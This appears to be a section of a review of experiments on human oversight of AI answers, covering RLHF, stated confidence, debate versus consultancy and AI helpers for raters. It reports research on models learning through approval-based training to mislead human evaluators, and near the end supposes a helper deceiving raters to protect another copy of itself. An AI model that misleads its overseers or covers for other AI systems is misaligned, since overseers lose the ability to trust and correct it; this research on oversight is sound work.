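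A model can become more accurate without becoming easier to supervise. An appendix to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes an experiment in which the researchers rewarded only correct outputs. Accuracy went up, and people's false approvals rose much less. But their overall approval rose only slightly or even fell. The training had not rewarded good explanations, so people often found the answers to the story questions unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure.

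Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up may account for much of the original result. The code cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions. The second model, which scored the answers, was not given the stories, so it could only reward arguments that sounded plausible.

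When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had stayed at around 50%. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the original set-ups and none of the tests with human evaluators. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and question only how strong the effect is in ordinary training. The original researchers told them that they had left the information out deliberately, because human raters often lack the full facts too.

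The dispute makes the 2024 figures a poor guide to how much more convincing errors become in the models that companies train now. It also suggests that the effect depends on whether raters have enough information to reward a model for being right rather than for sounding right. A rater who has to judge answers about tax law in an unfamiliar country, without any sources, can only reward the model for sounding right.

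### Stated confidence as a cue

Developers could try to replace the missing cues by having an AI state its confidence in each answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this with 184 people and 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own.

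The AI was right on half of the 20 puzzles. Its confidence label was calibrated on eight puzzles, meaning that it was high when the AI was right and low when it was wrong. The label was miscalibrated on seven, with high and low reversed, and medium on the remaining five. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was calibrated, but by only 2 points when it was miscalibrated.

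Misleading confidence labels led to both over-reliance and under-reliance. When the AI was right but unsure, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it if the AI was confident than if it was unsure. Most kept it even when the AI was confident, which again suggests that knowing the answer is the best protection. Each puzzle had the same label for everyone, so some of the difference may be due to the puzzles.

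If reviewers follow confidence labels, most of the errors they miss will be ones the AI made with high confidence. A model that sounds equally sure of everything is in effect labelling every answer "high". To avoid this, its developer has to calibrate its confidence, which is hardest on the questions where reviewers most need help.

### The reviewer's own ability

People can differ greatly in how well they do the same reviewing job. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study of facial recognition, where software typically proposes a match and a person reviews it. David Dobolyi and his colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test of face recognition and found that ability varied widely. The highest scorers agreed most with the six algorithms in the study. Dobolyi says an average person may be no better than a given algorithm, and that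 organisations need to measure how good each reviewer is.

The study measured reviewers' agreement with the algorithms, not whether they caught the algorithms' false matches. The best reviewers may agree with an algorithm because both are usually right. But both might also misjudge the same pairs of faces, in which case even a very able reviewer would catch few of the algorithm's mistakes.

Working with an AI may also erode a reviewer's skills, as Bainbridge feared. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI can become worse at diagnosis without it. Such a loss would matter most when the AI misses something, because the doctor then has to find it unaided.

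However, a doctor who does worse without the AI hasn't necessarily become worse at noticing its mistakes while using it. To test this directly, researchers could plant errors in the AI's output, measure how many doctors catch before and after several months of using it, and compare the change with that in doctors who worked without AI during those months.

People may also learn little from an AI that helps them. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake and discussed their judgements with an AI. The discussions reduced people's belief in false news, but didn't give them any lasting skill at recognising it. A reviewer who appears to be improving may only be getting better help from the AI, and her employer won't know unless she also judges some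 items without it.

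## Experiments in which people judge answers from a stronger model

A person who knows less than an AI may still judge its answers correctly if she has the right help. The best-known proposal for providing that help is debate, in which two AI agents argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the agents to win these debates.

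Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that whether debate works depends on facts about people. In their example, a woman asks two agents where to go on holiday, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. She can follow both points, even though she might not have thought of them herself. They hope that the most convincing case an agent can make is also a true one, because its opponent will expose anything false.

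This hope fails if the judge accepts whatever fits her existing beliefs, because the agents then learn to exploit those beliefs. Irving and Askell suspect, from intuition, that debate amplifies the judge's existing ability, so that it helps judges above some threshold and misleads those below it. To find out whether people are above that threshold, they called on social scientists to run experiments, at first with people playing the AI agents.

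### An early success and a second look at it

Researchers testing oversight of a stronger model need questions that the judge can't answer but someone else can mark. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. An answer key replaced the experts. Five people answered 100 specialised exam questions. Another five answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story. Participants could question an unreliable language model however they liked.

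People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Bowman and colleagues saw this as an encouraging sign that people could get good answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it closely. The results come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person in each group who had beaten the model without help.

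Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found no sign that longer ones led to better answers, as they might have if cross-examination had produced the gains. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the story questions, conversation length made no difference.

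Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The message counts don't prove this, since people probably talk for longer about harder questions. But the strategy would be enough to outperform both the person alone and the model alone. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. If she defers on the rest, she will be right 79% of the time. She catches 30% of the model's errors, but only on questions she could already answer, so she will catch none once the model can answer all of those correctly.

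This can't explain the gains on the story questions, because nobody could have known those answers beforehand.

### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants' own knowledge would be little help. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then gave a final estimate. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

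In the instructions, the experimenters warned participants that the model was "right most of the time, but not always". They also taught participants to reset the conversation and ask again to see whether the model would contradict itself, and checked that participants had understood.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied the model's direct answers. These results can be split approximately by whether the model was right, using the paper's counts.

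| Model's direct answer | Number of cases | Participant right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | 82% |
| Wrong | 192 | 38% |

The human judges caught 72 of the model's 192 errors but also rejected about 103 right answers, so their judgement lowered overall accuracy. They were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a signal detection sensitivity of about 0.6.

Even the 38% overstates how often participants overcame the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it. In another 12, participants found nothing useful, seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, already knew the answer, or looked it up elsewhere. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the errors, in which participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies.

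These 40 cases are good evidence of epistemic vigilance, but they depended on a model that contradicted itself when questioned. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

The probabilities show a similar pattern. Participants moved toward the model's direct answer by an average of 1.51 in log odds when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong, so they could partly tell wrong answers from right ones. For someone who began undecided, these shifts would mean becoming 82% confident in a right answer and 69% confident in a wrong one.

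Before asking questions, half of the participants also read an argument from the model for each of the two answers. These participants moved less toward the model's direct answer. One who started undecided would have become 74% confident in it, compared with 83% in the other group. The group that read the arguments was also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though this comes from an exploratory analysis. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but the difference was not significant.

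### Checking the answers online

Participants in that experiment spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and couldn't consult outside sources. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

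Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group got 73% right, and the group without the list got 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups would have done at least as well by copying GPT-4. The list didn't help people catch GPT-4's errors, and it made them move less toward GPT-4's correct answers.

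In an experiment reported in Recchia and colleagues' 2026 conference paper, doing their own research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in a second wave of the experiment, which paid an extra $15 for each correct answer. One participant explained that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another leaned toward GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

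Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who searches and finds no contradiction does have some reason to become more confident. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If someone starts out 75% confident that an answer is right, her confidence should rise to 80% if she finds no contradiction and fall to 33% if she finds one. Her average confidence across all the wrong answers should then fall from 75% to 66%, whereas in the experiment average confidence in wrong answers rose.

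Bias could explain this result, but so could a lack of evidence, because people can't weigh a contradiction they never find. The researchers asked experts to review GPT-4's lists of suggestions for the 12 questions it had got wrong, and the experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. The topics were also hard to learn in 20 minutes. To separate bias from a lack of evidence, researchers could give everyone the same documents and vary only which answer the AI had endorsed.

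Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The ten people's scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answers without the lists. Seeing GPT-4's answers may therefore have helped weaker participants and held back stronger ones. This is tentative, because the group was small and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random.

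### What a warning achieves

All the participants who saw AI answers in these two experiments received a warning, so the results can't show how they would have behaved without one. A warning isn't enough, though. In the first experiment, people who had just passed a test on the instructions still missed 62% of the model's errors.

The warning is also partly a recommendation to trust the model, because someone with no opinion of her own should accept the answer of a source that is usually right. These participants did barely better than chance on their own, so they seldom had grounds to overrule the model, yet they rejected about 18% of its right answers. They also accepted too many of its wrong answers, and a general warning can't fix both problems.

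To measure the effect of a warning, researchers would have to show several groups the same answers and tell each group a different error rate. They could also test whether giving a separate rate for each subject area works better than giving an overall one.

### One adviser or two opponents

Many tests of debate compare it with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer the experimenter has assigned. The assigned answer is right half the time, and the judge can usually ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as this judge.

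Michael and colleagues introduced the comparison between debate and consultancy in 2023, and Khan and colleagues used it again in 2024. In both studies, the advisers could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges were more accurate with debate. In the 2023 study, many of the human judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate would have a strong reason to bring up.

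Recchia and colleagues write that judges in Khan's study agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. The consultant's answer is right only half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it will score 50%, however able the consultant is.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 people who already held strong views about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. They judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, with advice from copies of GPT-4o that had access to reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% over 448 debates and fell from 61% to 60% over 448 consultancies.

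The small average change in consultancy hides a lot of movement, as the table shows.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argues for | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 90% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 19% |

Judges were more likely to change their minds when the consultant was right. But a consultant arguing for a wrong answer talked half of them out of a correct one. With the rows combined, 61% of judges were right before talking to a consultant who was wrong, and 37% were right afterwards.

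People with mainstream views were easier to mislead. Among those who started out right, wrong consultants talked 60% of the mainstream group out of their answer, compared with 39% of the sceptics. Among those who started out wrong, right consultants persuaded 78% of the mainstream group and 72% of the sceptics. The sceptics seem to have been more discerning, though each figure comes from 40 to 76 sessions. Debate helped both groups by about 7 percentage points.

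Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft or quantum computing, and then chose again after a debate or a consultancy. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

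| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41% | 51% |
| Right after | 58% | 49% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 21% | 20% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4% | 23% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, then 68% | 57%, then 73% |

Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of people, but consultancy misled many more. Consultancy also raised confidence more, though it didn't improve accuracy. An employer who relied on judges' confidence would therefore have trusted the less accurate group.

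The 16-point gain from debate probably overstates its benefit, because that group happened to start with low accuracy. Two other groups read debates before discussing them with others, and the debates raised their accuracy from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Across all three groups, the share of people who were right rose from 48% to 59%, so about four in ten were still wrong after hearing both sides of a question with only two possible answers.

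### Is a model that is wrong half the time a fair test?

A real overseer usually works with a model that is mostly right and argues for the answer it would have given anyway, an arrangement researchers call open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with another oversight method than with open consultancy from a frontier model. Carro and colleagues' experiment does not provide one, because their consultant also argued for assigned statements.

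People behaved surprisingly similarly in the two kinds of experiment. Rahman's judges caught 37% of the consultant's wrong answers and rejected 16% of its right ones. The people who questioned GPT-3.5 caught 38% and rejected 18%, although that model was wrong only a quarter of the time. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the subjects and models were different. But neither experiment gave people long to learn how often the model was wrong, so people in both may have been responding mainly to its arguments.

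The effect of these habits on accuracy depends heavily on the error rate. With a consultant that is right half the time, they give 60% accuracy, more than the 50% a judge would get by copying its answers. With a model that is right three-quarters of the time, they give 72%, less than the 75% from copying. The next table applies Rahman's results to 1,000 answers from such a model, assuming that people would judge as well as they did in the experiment and that debate judges wouldn't know which answer the model favoured.

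| What the judge hears | Errors corrected (of 250) | Right answers overturned (of 750) | Final accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and copies the model | 0 | 0 | 75% | undefined |
| The model's case for its answer | 93 | 120 | 72% | 0.7 |
| A debate between both answers | 175 | 224 | 70% | 1.1 |

Judges are better at telling right answers from wrong ones with debate than with consultancy. They correct nearly twice as many errors, but they also overturn many more right answers. Debate would be the better choice here if missing an error did at least 1.3 times as much harm as overturning a right answer. If the model were right 95% of the time, that threshold would rise to about eight times. A developer with an accurate model might therefore use debate to flag answers for further checks instead of treating the judge's verdict as final.

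The judge may also find out or guess which answer the model favours. For example, someone asked to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals already knows what the model claims. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this alone could bias the judge before the debate begins, and they recommend testing for it by showing judges the model's own answer first.

A model's own errors may also differ from the ones it is assigned to defend. A consultant assigned the wrong answer has to argue against evidence that could have led it to the right one. A model that goes wrong by itself may have been misled by the available evidence, which could also mislead the judge and perhaps both debaters.

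An experiment with a 50% error rate mainly tests whether people can judge arguments. It can't test whether they would keep checking after weeks of correct answers, and even a 25% error rate is far too high for that. Carro's judges each saw only one exchange, so they had no time to become complacent.

The models in these experiments (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the assistant Bowman's participants used) are also far weaker than those available in late 2026. Stronger models probably make fewer errors on questions like these, but the remaining errors may be harder for people to find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues on four oversight games, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

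## Experiments in which AI helps people rate AI outputs

A developer can also give raters an AI helper that looks up evidence, points out flaws or suggests a rating while they judge another model's output. Researchers call this rater assistance and hope it will produce human-AI complementarity, in which a person and an AI together judge better than either does alone.

People working with AI seldom do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

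Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier work in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find, read and code 420 papers on generative AI. They report that people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers.

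So a rater who is worse than the AI helping her will usually improve with its help, but her employer would usually get even better ratings from the AI alone. Neither meta-analysis measures how many of the AI's errors people caught. *AutoAnalysis* also found that people gained more when the AI explained its answers. That would also happen if explanations made people accept more answers from a mostly correct AI, so it isn't evidence that explanations help people notice errors.

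### A helper that points out bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to help raters with a model that criticises computer code. The model, CriticGPT, is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to quote parts of a program and say what is wrong with them. To get programs with known errors, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. Other contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, taking about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than they did.

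Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. These contractors wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments, so they clearly weren't accepting everything. Each comment pointed to a particular piece of code that they could check, which probably helped. They added their own comments less often, so they may well have overlooked bugs that CriticGPT missed. Skitka's students were similarly prone to missing events that their automated aid failed to announce.

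### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people helped most when the AI was unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind also used an AI's confidence to decide which cases people should judge (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Their raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. The researchers used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct label for each sentence.

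Jain and colleagues also built an AI rater from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It divided a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether these supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people who rated them without help were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time.

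The researchers then kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority vote otherwise. The human vote decided 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human votes corrected a net 30 sentences, which raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%. The true gain may be a little smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

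This is complementarity, but it leaves a large gap in oversight. The AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were on the 280 sentences that people reviewed. The rest, more than half, were on sentences where the AI was confident, so no person saw them.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences it was unsure about. The AI was worse than people at judging these sentences, but it might still have found useful evidence. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, each with a separate group of about 70 people. Some groups saw only the search results, or the results plus selected quotations. Others also saw the AI's reasoning, its verdict, its confidence or some combination of these.

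The table shows three of the ten groups. The 45% figure was calculated from the other numbers. The sensitivity figures count any rating that differed from the AI's verdict as a rejection, whether or not the rater saw that verdict.

| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% | 67% | 0.9 |
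| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% | 1.2 |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% | 1.0 |

Raters who saw everything except the confidence score did best when the AI was right but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Their sensitivity hardly changed, so the reasoning and verdict mainly made them more willing to agree with the AI. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Only this group had a statistically significant gain in overall accuracy.

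When the AI was wrong, showing people only its verdict did not significantly reduce their accuracy. Showing the verdict with a confidence score did, though less than showing it with reasons. This is compatible with the fact-checkers giving an AI's probabilities too little weight, since people can both over-rely and under-rely on the same AI. Showing arguments for both verdicts, a simple form of debate, neither helped nor hurt. Raters may have ignored the arguments because they had twice as much text to read as in the next longest version.

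Jain and colleagues told raters in the instructions that the helper was still learning and could make mistakes, and warned them again in a notice above its output that it could be misleading. The raters still over-relied on it, as research on automation predicts when warnings are general, although the study had no group without a warning for comparison.

Saving effort doesn't easily explain the over-reliance either, because people spent longer on each sentence with every kind of help than with none. They may have spent that time reading the AI's output instead of searching for themselves.

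Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters were right 67% of the time with the bonus and 61% without it. But raters with the bonus who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the bonus. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, higher pay reduced over-reliance. Most raters in the Jain study scored well below 80% on these difficult sentences, so they may have thought the bonus was out of reach, which could explain the difference.

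An AI's verdict could influence people by changing how they search. After reading that a sentence is accurate, with reasons, they may look only for support, whereas people who read three quotations still have to work out what the quotations imply. An AI that reached the wrong verdict may also have found the right page. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they classified the AI as right or wrong by its verdict alone, so some of the evidence in the "wrong" cases may have been good. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that people can resist bad evidence.

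### What practice did to the benefit

Jain and colleagues tested showing people evidence and using their ratings only for the sentences the AI was unsure about. They collected several ratings per sentence from 264 people, who saw the search results and quotations. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 unsure sentences. Using these votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 89.3% for people without help and 87.7% for the AI alone.

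However, the researchers opened this round to all previous participants, while the 89.3% came from the first round. Some of the two-point gain could therefore be due to practice.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. This suggests that practice improves accuracy a good deal. The table shows how the combined system did with these more practised raters.

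| Help on the AI's doubtful sentences | Accuracy of the combined system |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Everything, including the verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference, presumably because practised raters could find it themselves. The full output now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

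This result is a problem for any employer who tests a form of assistance once and then uses it for years. New raters need the most help, but assistance that benefits them at first may make the same people worse a few months later. The 91.3% figure is also limited as evidence, because skilled raters came close to it without help. Evidence may still help raters in subjects where practice doesn't make people much better at finding it, but this experiment doesn't show that.

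### Safety judgements with a helper

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. For some items, people judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. For others, they answered questions that tested factual and cultural knowledge, reasoning or bias, or judged which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers chose datasets on which both people and models made many mistakes.

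Shi and colleagues gave raters two kinds of help. In the first, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested its three most likely answers, with a short reason for each. The researchers hid the model's confidence and put the answers in random order, hoping that raters would compare them instead of taking the first. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could change those answers, and they answered the remaining questions and reviewed the result.

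Three people judged each item in each condition. Their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the three suggestions and 64.5% with the divided question.

The results look very different when split by whether the model's own answer was right. The next table shows this split for the three suggestions, scaled to 1,000 items.

| Sonnet's own answer | Items | People right without help | People right with three suggestions |
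|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With help, people got 48 more items right where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong, so their average accuracy barely changed. A developer who already has Sonnet's answers learns nothing new from the 48 extra correct judgements. She needs people for the 347 items Sonnet got wrong, and on those their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

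The divided questions had a similar effect. People's accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on items that Gemini got right and fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items it got wrong. This was the type of help that raised average accuracy overall, so a developer who chose it for that reason would have had raters who corrected fewer of the model's errors.

People correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe detailed plans for the household robot without help, 81.2% with three suggestions and 84.9% with divided questions. With help, they were more accurate on safe plans, which suggests that it made them more willing to approve. Sonnet also tends to approve. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted.

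### How the help went wrong

Raters seldom picked the right answer when Sonnet favoured a wrong one but also suggested the right one. Of the responses that chose a suggested answer in these cases, 11% were right on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about which reply a user preferred. Raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, but it may have written more convincing reasons for that answer, or the same features of the question may have misled both Sonnet and the raters.

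In one conversation, an AI assistant gave a user an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The correct label was "deceptive", and all three unaided raters chose it. Three other raters saw Sonnet's suggestions, which included both a reason for the correct label and an argument that the assistant's statement was truthful. Two of them accepted the argument that it was truthful.

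The divided questions were supposed to direct people's effort to the parts that the model found difficult. On the cultural questions, however, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing finished work. In another case, Gemini's smaller questions asked which of two replies was more empathetic and which was better overall, and it had already answered "Option B" to both. All three raters chose B, though the correct answer was A, which three unaided raters had chosen.

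### How far to trust these figures

Shi and colleagues warn that the differences between conditions are not estimates of the help's effect. They collected the data for the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. This is a particular problem for the robot plans, because 11 people made all the unaided judgements in that dataset, compared with 21 and 43 people in the aided groups. A few unusually careful people could have produced the high unaided score.

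The researchers also sorted items by whether the model answered correctly on its own in a separate test, not by whether the advice each rater saw was good. These can differ because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. On two datasets, the model could also search the web in the test but not when helping raters. The three suggestions lowered accuracy on one of these, a set of factual questions, by 26.3 points, probably because Sonnet was guessing at facts it would otherwise have looked up. So the figures show that aided people made more mistakes on the items the model got wrong, but they don't measure exactly how often people followed bad advice.

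Even so, the same pattern appears with two kinds of help and two models, and it matches what Jain and colleagues found when their raters saw verdicts with reasons. Differences between the groups are unlikely to explain all of it.

### Why combining judgements gains so little

If help makes people repeat the AI's mistakes, a developer might collect their judgements without it and combine the two afterwards. Shi and colleagues calculate how much she could gain. Let *O*, for opportunity, be the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong, and *R*, for risk, the share on which the AI is right and people are wrong. A perfect selector, which always picked the right answer when either had it, would beat the better of the two by

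$$\text{largest possible gain} = \min(O, R)$$

For unaided people and Sonnet, *O* was 12.7% and *R* was 15.5%. Perfect selection between their answers would therefore raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Although people were slightly less accurate than the models, they complemented each model better than the other model did, because their mistakes overlapped less with that model's mistakes.

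But nobody has a perfect rule for choosing between the two sources. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, model, kind of help and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the outcome was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone.

The rules failed most often on the safety tasks. Three of them, including one based on how consistently the model answered, missed about 59% of the corrections people could have made on the robot, deception and suspicious-agent items. On 39 unsafe household tasks, for example, people's correct refusals had no effect because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer every time. On the other five datasets, the three rules missed only 3% or 4%.

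An earlier project also gained very little from combining human and AI judgements. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, reasoning, long texts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the 952 test items, and the majority answer among human raters was right on 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, a gain of about four items, and the study was far too small to distinguish this from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and on the deception tasks the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

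Routing worked better for Jain and colleagues because their AI was less confident about the sentences it was likely to get wrong, and people did better than the AI on those sentences. Both conditions must hold for routing to work well. If an AI is confidently wrong about an unsafe plan, routing won't send the plan to the person who would have refused it.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, which raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. The researchers describe this as over-reliance, but people did no worse than without help when the model was wrong. The result is milder than Shi and colleagues' finding with similar help.

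When the model helped by dividing questions into parts, the final answers to all 17 deception items in the test were wrong. The model would divide a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, with none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues later told their helper to explain how each part related to the overall question, which may have prevented the worst of this problem.

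### Leaving the verdict to the reviewer

The best-supported design is an AI helper that gathers material and leaves the conclusion to the rater. Search results and quotations were the only help in these experiments that clearly improved accuracy without leading more raters to follow the AI's errors. Having raters answer before they see any AI output also keeps those first answers independent of it, though earlier experiments had mixed results on whether answering first improves raters' final decisions.

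There is little evidence for this advice. It comes from an old model and a single task, in which raters could usually find the answer on a web page. The benefit disappeared when raters had more practice. Rishub Jain led or jointly led all three of the projects by Jain, Xu and Shi, so other groups have yet to confirm the results.

It isn't obvious what evidence without a verdict would look like for other kinds of oversight. For example, a person can't look up on a web page whether a robot's plan is safe. An AI helper could list the objects the robot will handle and what will happen to each, or tell an engineer which files a command would delete, without saying whether to approve. None of these experiments tested such a list.

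Evidence can also mislead raters. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a program checked that every quotation came from the page it cited, but a helper could still choose genuine quotations that support only one side. This is a minor problem if the helper only makes honest mistakes, but a serious one if it might mislead raters deliberately, for example to protect another copy of itself. Comments that point out possible flaws, like CriticGPT's, can instead lead a reviewer to reject good work.

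Before using an AI helper, a developer should randomly assign reviewers to work with or without it, then compare how often each group is right on cases the helper gets wrong. Those cases should include errors the helper makes with high confidence, since people would not see these errors if they were sent only the low-confidence cases. The developer would also have to repeat the test as reviewers gain experience and whenever the helper changes.
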